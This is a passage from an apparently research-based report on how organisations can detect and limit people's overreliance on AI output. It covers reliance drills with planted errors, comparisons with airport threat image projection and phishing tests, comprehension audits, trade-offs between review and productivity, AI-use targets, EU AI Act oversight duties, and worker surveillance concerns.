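Nine people showed the last pattern, which would mislead anyone who counts follow-up questions as scrutiny. They suspected a mistake and asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They put these questions to the chatbot that had made the mistake, though a search engine might have helped them more, and its replies persuaded some of them to drop their objections.

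Four of the five patterns appeared in only one task, so they may not apply to other work. Liu and colleagues also labelled every window with the person's score for the whole task, so the patterns don't show what people were doing when they missed a particular mistake. They acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and that they had too little data to build a predictive model.

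The researchers could link behaviour to overreliance only because they had planted the mistakes. An organisation that wanted to use similar signs would first have to plant mistakes in its own work, to find out whether its employees who paste whole paragraphs miss more mistakes. It would also have to record employees' clicks and keystrokes, which many would consider intrusive.

### How a reliance drill works

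Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in the AI output people use for their ordinary work. They consider someone overreliant who tries to follow AI advice on a problem that person would have solved better alone. In a reliance drill, an investigator either edits an AI system's output to make it worse or instructs the model to make a mistake. People who reject the mistake pass, and those who accept it are "potentially over-reliant".

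The investigator first chooses a mistake to plant that is serious enough to matter but not too obvious. If people could do the task perfectly given enough time, and small errors do real harm, a small mistake is enough. If speed also matters, a quick answer with a minor flaw may be better than a slow, perfect one, so the mistake has to be bad enough to outweigh the time the AI saves, and managers have to decide how bad that is. For cases where they can't, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity and treating a missed obvious mistake as stronger evidence of overreliance than a missed subtle one.

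The investigator then assesses the risk. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but is also the most likely to cause harm. Hunter and colleagues advise more caution where people work under time pressure or make irreversible decisions. They would let some doctors suspend drills, and would run drills for nuclear command and control only in a separate training environment.

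After the drill, the investigator checks whether anyone acted on the planted mistake and corrects any harm. They also watch for indirect effects, such as anxiety, excessive distrust of the AI, or people switching to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. Someone who fails first gets a warning, then a course on techniques such as checklists if they keep failing. If many people fail, the organisation should consider changing the process, for example by adding safeguards. In an extreme case, it could stop using the AI.

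Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error, and if a doctor tried to send that draft, the email system would block it.

The drill doesn't fully test Hunter and colleagues' definition of overreliance, because it doesn't measure how well the person would have done alone. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose in an AI-drafted email might have made the same mistake writing it themselves. The researchers try to avoid this problem by planting only mistakes that a competent person wouldn't make. A single missed error is also weak evidence under the break-even rule, since a sensible person might read routine emails quickly. Drills are more useful for estimating the share of errors that people catch, which is needed to apply the break-even rule and can't be calculated from a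 usage log.

No published report appears to describe an organisation running reliance drills on its own staff during ordinary work. Hunter and colleagues only outlined a trial, in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. Other researchers have planted errors in experiments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested people on AI-written plans with faults such as a missing step, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies in which people were shown invented AI content. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands resembled a drill, but it used paid testers in a test environment.

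### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors for years. Many countries require a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to some X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted it. Under EU rules, screeners who spot too few of these pictures must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

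Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. They considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Screeners found images unrealistic much more often when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%).

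Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fake threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. They still consider catch rates useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more fake threats also do better in a certification test. Planted errors in AI output may have the same strengths and weaknesses. Staff who catch 88% of them may catch fewer of the AI's own mistakes. But if the rate fell to 70% on planted errors of the same difficulty, that would be good evidence that scrutiny had declined.

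Planted errors may also make people more vigilant. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so as an AI system improves, its remaining mistakes could become harder to catch because people seldom see one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets as a remedy in four laboratory letter-search experiments. In the fourth, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. They found 74.4% of the real targets when others were planted and 68.7% when none were.

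The improvement came mainly from the letter that the researchers planted more often. People found 78.9% of the real examples of that letter, up from 70.5%. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could easily be chance. Drills that plant false citations may therefore do little to help people notice wrong sums, though searching for letters is very different from reviewing a report.

The researchers also planted targets far more often than Hunter and colleagues suggest for emails. In the first experiment, 50 of 300 displays, or one in six, contained a planted target. Planting errors that often at work might keep people alert, but the results would show how well they check during frequent drills rather than without them.

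### Fake phishing emails

Many organisations send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate the messages criminals use to steal passwords. Anyone who clicks on the link usually sees a short lesson. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months of these tests in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, which saw only an error message after clicking.

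The failure rate depended mostly on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. The lessons lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. If an organisation used the vacation email one month and the password email the next, its failure rate would fall by 29 points even if nobody had become more careful.

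The same thing could happen with reliance drills. To measure change over time, an organisation should draw planted errors at random from the same pool in each period, or grade their difficulty in advance. Grading works to some extent for phishing. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm and found that NIST's difficulty scale predicted how they responded to fake emails. Neither lectures nor interactive training made the employees much better at resisting the emails.

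One reason may be that people ignore the lessons. In Ho and colleagues' trial, more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at another company, concludes that phishing tests work by periodically reminding people of the threat, and that people lack attention more than knowledge. Similarly, Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even when people received no feedback on them. The course that Hunter and colleagues recommend for people who keep failing may therefore achieve less than the drills.

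Someone who fails repeatedly isn't necessarily becoming less careful. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one round, 20% clicked in the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, possibly in their jobs as well as their habits. The researchers estimate that clicking, and seeing the lesson that followed, raised the chance of clicking next time by only 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

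An organisation looking for habituation should compare the same people's results over time. Someone who misses many planted errors in every period may need help, but they haven't become habituated during the drills.

Hydari and colleagues' estimate doesn't establish that the lessons did harm, because everyone who clicked saw one, so the effect of the lesson can't be separated from that of the click. Ho and colleagues' randomised trial is better evidence, and it found a small benefit. The design of the lesson may still matter. In Hydari and colleagues' data, the increase in clicking almost disappeared after lessons that appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious emails. Telling people how to report a suspected AI mistake may similarly help after they fail a drill.

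### Objections to planting errors

Employees may object that drills deceive them. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling everyone that it plants errors, without saying when. Some deception remains, because the AI still gives people false information while they are trying to do their jobs. UC San Diego Health's employees knew about the phishing tests but not their dates, and were assured that the results wouldn't affect their employment. The same promise would make reliance drills fairer, especially since a competent person will sometimes fail one.

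The effect of reliance drills on morale is uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees viewed phishing tests favourably, and other studies that found stress and fatigue. The interviews were voluntary, so they may have missed the people who disliked the tests most. Reliance drills could also be more tiring than phishing tests, because people can delete a suspicious email in seconds but may need several minutes to check a paragraph.

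A planted error could harm a patient or customer. Blocking an email that contains the error prevents the most direct harm, but a doctor who believed the error might still repeat it to a patient in person. The system should therefore reveal the error as soon as the doctor tries to send the email. A software team could keep any change that contains a planted error out of the live program. If an organisation can't reliably stop the output in time, it should use a training environment and accept a less realistic result.

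Drills might also make people distrust the AI too much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI system that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and they used it less when they saw more errors. Drills would usually add far fewer errors. If an AI system is wrong 2% of the time, planting an error in one output per thousand raises the apparent error rate only to about 2.1%. But if the system is wrong only once in a thousand outputs, the same drills double the apparent rate.

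Telling people immediately which errors were planted should help them ignore those errors when judging the AI. The organisation should also record how often people reject correct output. If staff catch more planted errors but also reject twice as much correct output as before, they may simply have become more suspicious.

Planted errors may also be more common or easier to spot than real ones, as they seem to be at airports. An organisation can make them more realistic by reusing mistakes its AI system has made. But its records will mostly contain mistakes that somebody noticed, which are probably the easier ones to spot, so it should include some that were found only after people had approved the work.

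### How many planted errors it takes

A small number of planted errors reveals little, even if the errors are realistic. The table shows the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, for someone who catches every planted error.

| Planted errors, all caught | The true miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

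The third row follows because a person who misses 10% of errors has a 0.9²⁹ chance, just under 5%, of catching 29 in a row. Failures can also mislead, because someone who catches 90% of errors has a 41% chance of missing at least one of five. A rule that sends people on a course after a single failure would therefore send many good reviewers.

Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more planted errors. An organisation needs about 200 before the change and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 90% from one of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. At one error per thousand emails, that means 200,000 emails in each period. If each doctor sends 20 AI-drafted emails a day, 500 doctors would take about a month to send 200,000. A single doctor would need more than six years to receive even 29 planted errors, so drills this rare can measure scrutiny across a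 large organisation but not by an individual.

Planting more errors would give faster results, but it would also disrupt work more and make the error rate less realistic. A test outside normal work could give one person 29 errors in a few days, though people who know they are taking a test will probably check more carefully than usual.

With enough planted errors, an organisation can also estimate how many real ones got through. If people catch 80% of planted errors and have found 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which ten got through. This estimate is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones. If people catch only 60% of real errors, for example, there were about 67, and about 27 got through.

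### Asking people to explain the work

A person can catch planted errors without understanding the work well enough to take responsibility for it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which test understanding directly. They designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code.

Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before questioning the people responsible. The questioning would resemble an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. The team would get short notice so that they couldn't learn the material just for the audit. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

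The team would have to explain in depth how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They would need a good but less detailed grasp of the results. They wouldn't have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, since that is often beyond current science. For each important aspect, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer.

The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company would have to pause releasing anything that depended on the work until the team had corrected the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its authority to release products. Bodkin and colleagues do not want individuals disciplined, partly so that people have less reason to cheat.

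The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also using warning signs, such as shorter reviews, to choose what to audit. They don't treat those signs as proof, because a team's understanding can decline while its review figures stay the same.

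Audits fit the view that overreliance harms skill and understanding, and they don't require putting false information into real work. But they could miss people who understand the work and don't check it. An engineer might explain the payment system well and still approve a faulty change without reading the code. A planted error could reveal this. A team can also pass an audit because one member understands a component that the others approve without understanding it.

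The audits would be expensive, since auditors need as much expertise as the people they question. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits have not yet been used in practice and that the grading criteria need refinement. A trial could compare audit results with usage logs from the same teams to find which changes in the logs accompany a loss of understanding.

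## Balancing checks against productivity

Audits, planted errors and ordinary reviews all take time that people could spend on other work, so an organisation that uses AI to produce more has to decide how much of the gain to give up for checking. Output figures are a poor guide to that decision because they rise immediately, while the harm from weaker checking may appear much later or in records that nobody compares with those figures.

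### What a doubling of output left out

He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

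AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, and with coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. They estimated that adopting and using AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, when everyone's output rose at once. Better models and automated reviewers may have contributed, but so may other changes at the company. The company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other companies should probably expect a smaller increase.

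The company's capacity to review code grew much more slowly than its output.

| Measure | Change over the study |
|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | From 89% to 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | From about 19% to about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many without comment. Changes that received written human feedback took longer to merge. Before output rose, the slowest tenth of these took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by merging more changes without comments from human reviewers, which counted as success when measured by the number of merged pull requests.

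*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Coding activity, measured by commits (saved sets of changes), rose by as much as 180%. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work on their own, which can't publish releases.

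Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. In their model, AI output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version shows what this means. Let c be the amount of code and h the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important. Then

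output = (0.5 × c⁻³ + 0.5 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Tripling the code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Tripling the code and doubling human effort raises output by 131%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the pattern explains why a team can write far more code and release only a little more software.

The team still has good reason to keep its reviews. Human effort also includes testing, polishing and working out what users want, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of these apps found almost no users, and less review might only add more of them. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer suggests making teams smaller and moving resources to the later stages by retraining or hiring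 people.

### Whether reverts are a good enough sign of quality

He and colleagues' most reassuring finding is that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of changes as human review declined. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which it probably is, but it is much weaker evidence that quality held up.

The number of reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level. The share of changes that were reverted fell because total changes rose more, to about 1.8 times. If each reverted change had done as much damage as before, damage per developer would have grown by about 40% while the company's quality figure improved.

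Growth also distorts the revert rate because mistakes take time to find. The company's total output grew by roughly 9% a month. If a mistake takes three months to find, the company counts the revert in a month with about 30% more changes than the month of the mistake. The revert rate then looks about 23% lower than it would if output were steady.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it, and developers often choose to repair it. At this company, bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, more than new features (2.1 times) or changes overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same project, but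 the researchers had no file-level data to connect a fix with the change it repaired.

Some faults would never lead to a revert, such as an unnoticed security hole or a design that makes every later change harder. A company should keep counting reverts, since they are easy to count and a sharp rise would be a clear warning. To decide whether it can safely reduce review, it also needs to trace customer incidents, security faults and later repairs back to the changes that caused them.

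### What oversight costs the people who do it

The burden of a check is usually measured in minutes, but checking also tires people. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) compares early studies of generative AI with decades of research on automation. In both, people moved from producing work to evaluating it, and found the evaluation demanding. Some programmers compared using an early coding assistant to proofreading. High workload leaves less attention for monitoring, so people miss more errors, and recovering from those errors adds to the workload.

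A 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published in Harvard Business Review, suggests that the burden persists with newer tools. The survey covered 1,488 US workers at large companies, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). Rogelberg writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026) that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

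According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry," the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. ITPro reports that the figure was 18% in software engineering and development. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it.

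These figures don't establish that checking causes the fatigue. People who oversee a lot of AI work may have harder jobs, and tired people may remember their work as more demanding. The question about brain fry also combined using AI, interacting with it and overseeing it, so someone who rarely checked anything might have answered yes. 14% more effort on a rating scale can't be converted into minutes or dollars. BCG's survey is a reason to ask reviewers how they are coping, but an organisation can't use it to work out how much review is too much.

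Fatigue makes checks less valuable because tired reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes. Suppose 5% of code changes are wrong, each mistake costs $2,000, and a check takes half an hour. A fresh reviewer who catches 70% of mistakes prevents an average loss of $140 an hour. If the same reviewer catches only 40% by late afternoon, the figure falls to $80. An organisation that responds to more AI output by extending review hours will get less from the added hours than it could by spreading the work among more people.

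### Interfaces that make people think first

Software can also make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One interface asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they simply saw the AI's advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought also benefited more than others.

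Not every such exercise has to be so unpopular. The experiment with faulty AI-written plans tested two exercises, in which people either examined a plan's assumptions or considered what would happen if something changed. Examining the assumptions reduced overreliance most, without measurably increasing mental effort. People considered the other exercise more helpful, so user ratings are a poor way to choose between such designs.

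Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the decision. If staff time costs $60 an hour, a 30-second pause costs 50 cents. A routine email with a 2% chance of a $50 mistake has an expected loss of $1, so the pause would have to prevent half of all mistakes to pay for itself. A contract clause with a 1% chance of a $50,000 mistake has an expected loss of $500, so the pause would have to prevent only one mistake in a thousand.

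Making people decide first can take far more than half a minute. If engineers had to write each function before they saw the AI's version, they would have little reason to use the AI. A quicker exercise would be to write down, before reading the AI's code, one test that could show it was wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, many people ran extra checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, so choosing the test deliberately might help more than waiting. Nobody appears to have tested this exercise.

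### Targets that reward people for relying more

Some employers have instead set targets for how much staff use AI. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. More people tried the assistant after the rule took effect, but many stopped at almost exactly 200 queries, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

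The company then lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare the branches. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. The change in other queries was too small to distinguish from chance. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. This may be because employees spent less time on pointless queries, but the result comes from one company and one kind of job.

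A target like this also distorts the data an organisation would use to detect overreliance. Suppose an employee sends 200 queries a month, 62 of them only to meet the target. The employee accepts the answers to 30% of the real queries without checking them, and checks none of the answers to the other 62.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries sent as padding, all unchecked | 62 | 8 |
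| Real queries | 138 | 132 |
| Real answers accepted unchecked | 30% | 30% |
| All answers left unchecked | 52% | 34% |

The overall rate falls by 18 percentage points, although the employee checks real answers as often as before. A manager who knew only the overall rate might praise the staff for becoming more careful.

The conflict would remain even if everyone sent honest queries. An employee who takes three minutes to check each answer needs ten hours a month to check 200, and those hours don't count toward the target. Someone who accepts every answer without checking can meet the target more easily. Axios notes that some employers measure AI use in performance reviews, a practice that could reward the same behaviour that a reliance measure would flag.

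By mid-2026, several large companies had moved to curb heavy AI use, mainly because of cost. O'Brien reports in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026) that Meta had run an internal competition rewarding employees for using more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems read and write. By June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). A cap removes the reward for inflating use but doesn't reward people for checking AI's work. It could even discourage them from using a second AI system to test the first one's work.

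A target for finished work is harder to game than one for queries. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found no sign that engineers had split their work into smaller pieces to raise the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But reviewers still got no credit under the target for stopping a bad change. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly they review them.

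Those targets need care too. If a company rewards comments, reviewers can write trivial ones, and if it rewards time spent reviewing, they can leave a page open. A target based on the share of planted errors that a whole team catches would be harder to meet without reading the work.

### Where an hour of review prevents the most loss

An organisation can't review everything if AI output keeps growing faster than the number of reviewers. The break-even rule shows whether a single check is worth its cost. To choose among checks that compete for the same hours, it helps to divide the loss each one prevents by the time it takes:

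loss prevented per hour = p × d × L ÷ t

where p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors a check catches, L the loss from an error and t the length of the check in hours. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of mistakes in three kinds of work.

| Work | Outputs that are wrong | Loss from a mistake | Time per check | Loss prevented per check | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | 2% | $50 | 3 minutes | $0.70 | $14 |
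| Code changes | 5% | $2,000 | 30 minutes | $70 | $140 |
| Contract clauses | 1% | $50,000 | 60 minutes | $350 | $350 |

An hour spent checking contract clauses prevents 25 times as much loss as an hour spent checking emails, even though the clauses take the longest to check and contain the fewest mistakes. A manager who tried to check as many outputs as possible would start with the emails and prevent less loss per hour.

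Suppose the organisation produces 1,000 emails, 100 code changes and 20 contract clauses a week. Checking all of them would take 120 hours, and reviewers have 60. They could check a random half of everything, or start with the work where an hour of checking prevents the most loss.

| Work | Half of everything: hours | Loss prevented | Highest return first: hours | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
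| Routine emails | 25 | $350 | 0 | $0 |
| Code changes | 25 | $3,500 | 40 | $5,600 |
| Contract clauses | 10 | $3,500 | 20 | $7,000 |
| Total | 60 | $7,350 | 60 | $12,600 |

The second plan prevents 71% more loss in the same time. It also shows that adding reviewers is worthwhile only until the remaining code changes are covered, which would take ten more hours. The next 50 hours would go to emails, where checking would cost $3,000 at $60 an hour and prevent $700 in losses. Requiring people to check everything would waste that money, and tired reviewers might also do worse on the contracts.

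The ranking depends on estimates that may be badly wrong. If reviewers caught fewer than 28% of the mistakes in contract clauses, an hour on clauses would prevent less loss than an hour on code. The error rate is even harder to estimate when mistakes are rare. If a lawyer thoroughly examined 100 clauses and found one mistake, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. The loss prevented per hour would then be between about $9 and $1,900. An organisation shouldn't move all its reviewers based on one such estimate.

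The return can also fall during a check. Suppose the first 20 minutes on a contract clause catch half of the mistakes, and another 40 minutes raise the share to 70%. The first 20 minutes prevent losses at a rate of $750 an hour, and the next 40 at $150 an hour, barely more than a code review does. If reviewers had very little time, they would do better to spend 20 minutes on every clause before spending an hour on any of them.

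The calculation leaves out the value of what reviewers learn, which matters to anyone who thinks the main harm of overreliance is lost skill. At the success rates in the experiment with silent defects, an hour of code review by a beginner would prevent $34 in losses, compared with $114 for an advanced programmer. The organisation would therefore lose about $80 for each hour it assigned to a beginner instead, before accounting for any difference in pay. That loss may be reasonable if it means having experienced reviewers in five years, but an organisation that considered only this week's losses would never accept it.

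### Turning the calculation into a procedure

The organisation should start by grouping decisions by how serious a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it. Reversibility affects when to check as well as how much. People can review an internal test script after they start using it, because they can replace it the same afternoon, but they have to check a contract before anyone signs it. Reviewing some work after release also shortens the queue for work that must be checked beforehand.

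For each group, the organisation then chooses an outcome that measures harm and a behaviour that might change before the harm appears.

| Work | Usual check | Outcome to track | Behaviour to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine emails | Read a random 5% | Mistakes found in the sample, per 100 emails | Share that staff send without opening the draft |
| Code changes | Review payment code first, then other code as time allows | Faults traced to a change, weighted by harm | Share that staff merge without human review |
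| Contract clauses | Read every clause before signing | Mistakes a second lawyer finds in a sample | Share approved without opening the source documents |

The organisation needs both measures, because either can change without the other.

Reviewers read a random sample of emails to detect changes in the error rate. Reading 50 of the 1,000 emails takes two and a half hours a week and costs $150 at $60 an hour, but prevents only about $35 in losses, leaving a net cost of $115 a week. Checking every email would become worthwhile if more than about 8.6% contained a mistake. Over four weeks, reviewers would expect to find about three mistakes in the sample if the error rate were still 2%, but 14 if it had risen to 10%. After such a rise, the organisation would learn within a month that leaving most emails unread no longer made sense.

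When a figure crosses its limit, someone should find out why before anyone is penalised, since many alarms will be false. They could first check whether the tasks, the users or the model have changed, and whether reviewers have a backlog. Then they could read a sample of the outputs that people accepted, and plant errors if the sample is too small to be conclusive. If the cause is a backlog, the organisation should add reviewers or slow the work down, because warning individual reviewers would achieve little. Penalties would also encourage people to make their records look better, for example by opening every source document without reading it.

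A new model makes the old calculation outdated. If the error rate for code changes fell from 5% to 1%, an hour of review would prevent a loss of $28, less than the reviewer's time costs. The organisation could then review only a sample of ordinary code, while still checking every change to payment code, where mistakes cost more. But it should first measure the new error rate on its own work. It also needs to re-estimate how many mistakes reviewers catch, because a better model may leave mainly subtle ones.

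He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, human review shrank as volume grew, and the company left a third of its changes to machines. Planning in advance would at least have let it choose which ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will have a legal duty to guard against overreliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who oversee them must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop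 the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

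Article 14 doesn't set a limit on unchecked acceptance or explain how to measure automation bias. Awareness of the bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. In the experiment with silent defects, participants missed most of the defects despite a warning that the automatic checks were limited. A company could teach its staff what automation bias is without improving their reviews, so evidence that they catch mistakes in realistic tests would be far more convincing.

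Most coding assistants and email tools fall outside these rules, so an organisation will usually have to decide for itself how closely to supervise them. However, the Act's high-risk uses include AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An employer that used AI to score how much each employee overrelied on AI could therefore face the oversight duties for that scoring system.

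### Why workers may object to being watched

Reliance measures can easily become another form of workplace surveillance. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then questioned why she took so long with each patient. She often used interpreters to speak with patients who had chronic illnesses. She described feeling "not trusted, not appreciated" and eventually went on medical leave.

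An employer that measured reliance by the time staff spent checking might instead ask why someone was so quick. This would be the same mistake, because neither figure shows whether the person did the job well. A lawyer who knows a type of contract thoroughly may check a clause in ten minutes and catch more than a colleague who takes an hour.

Workers also object that they don't know what their employers collect or who else receives it. Bussewitz cites an investigation that found some common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with outside companies without clearly disclosing it. New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine are among the US states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring. Where no such law applies, employees may have no easy way to find out. Recording clicks and keystrokes to detect overreliance would collect much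 more than the organisation needs, since the same records could reveal private messages or how often someone takes a break.

An organisation can avoid much of this by telling staff what it records and why, involving them in choosing the measures, deleting detailed records quickly and reporting results only for teams. It should also rule out using the results to decide pay or dismissals, because the outcome figures depend on people reporting their mistakes, and people who fear punishment have a reason to hide them.

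Reporting results by team prevents a manager from seeing which person needs help. This probably matters little in most workplaces, because one person's results are rarely reliable enough to show whether they need it. Team leaders can still offer help to someone whose work contains serious mistakes, as they would have done before the organisation used AI.
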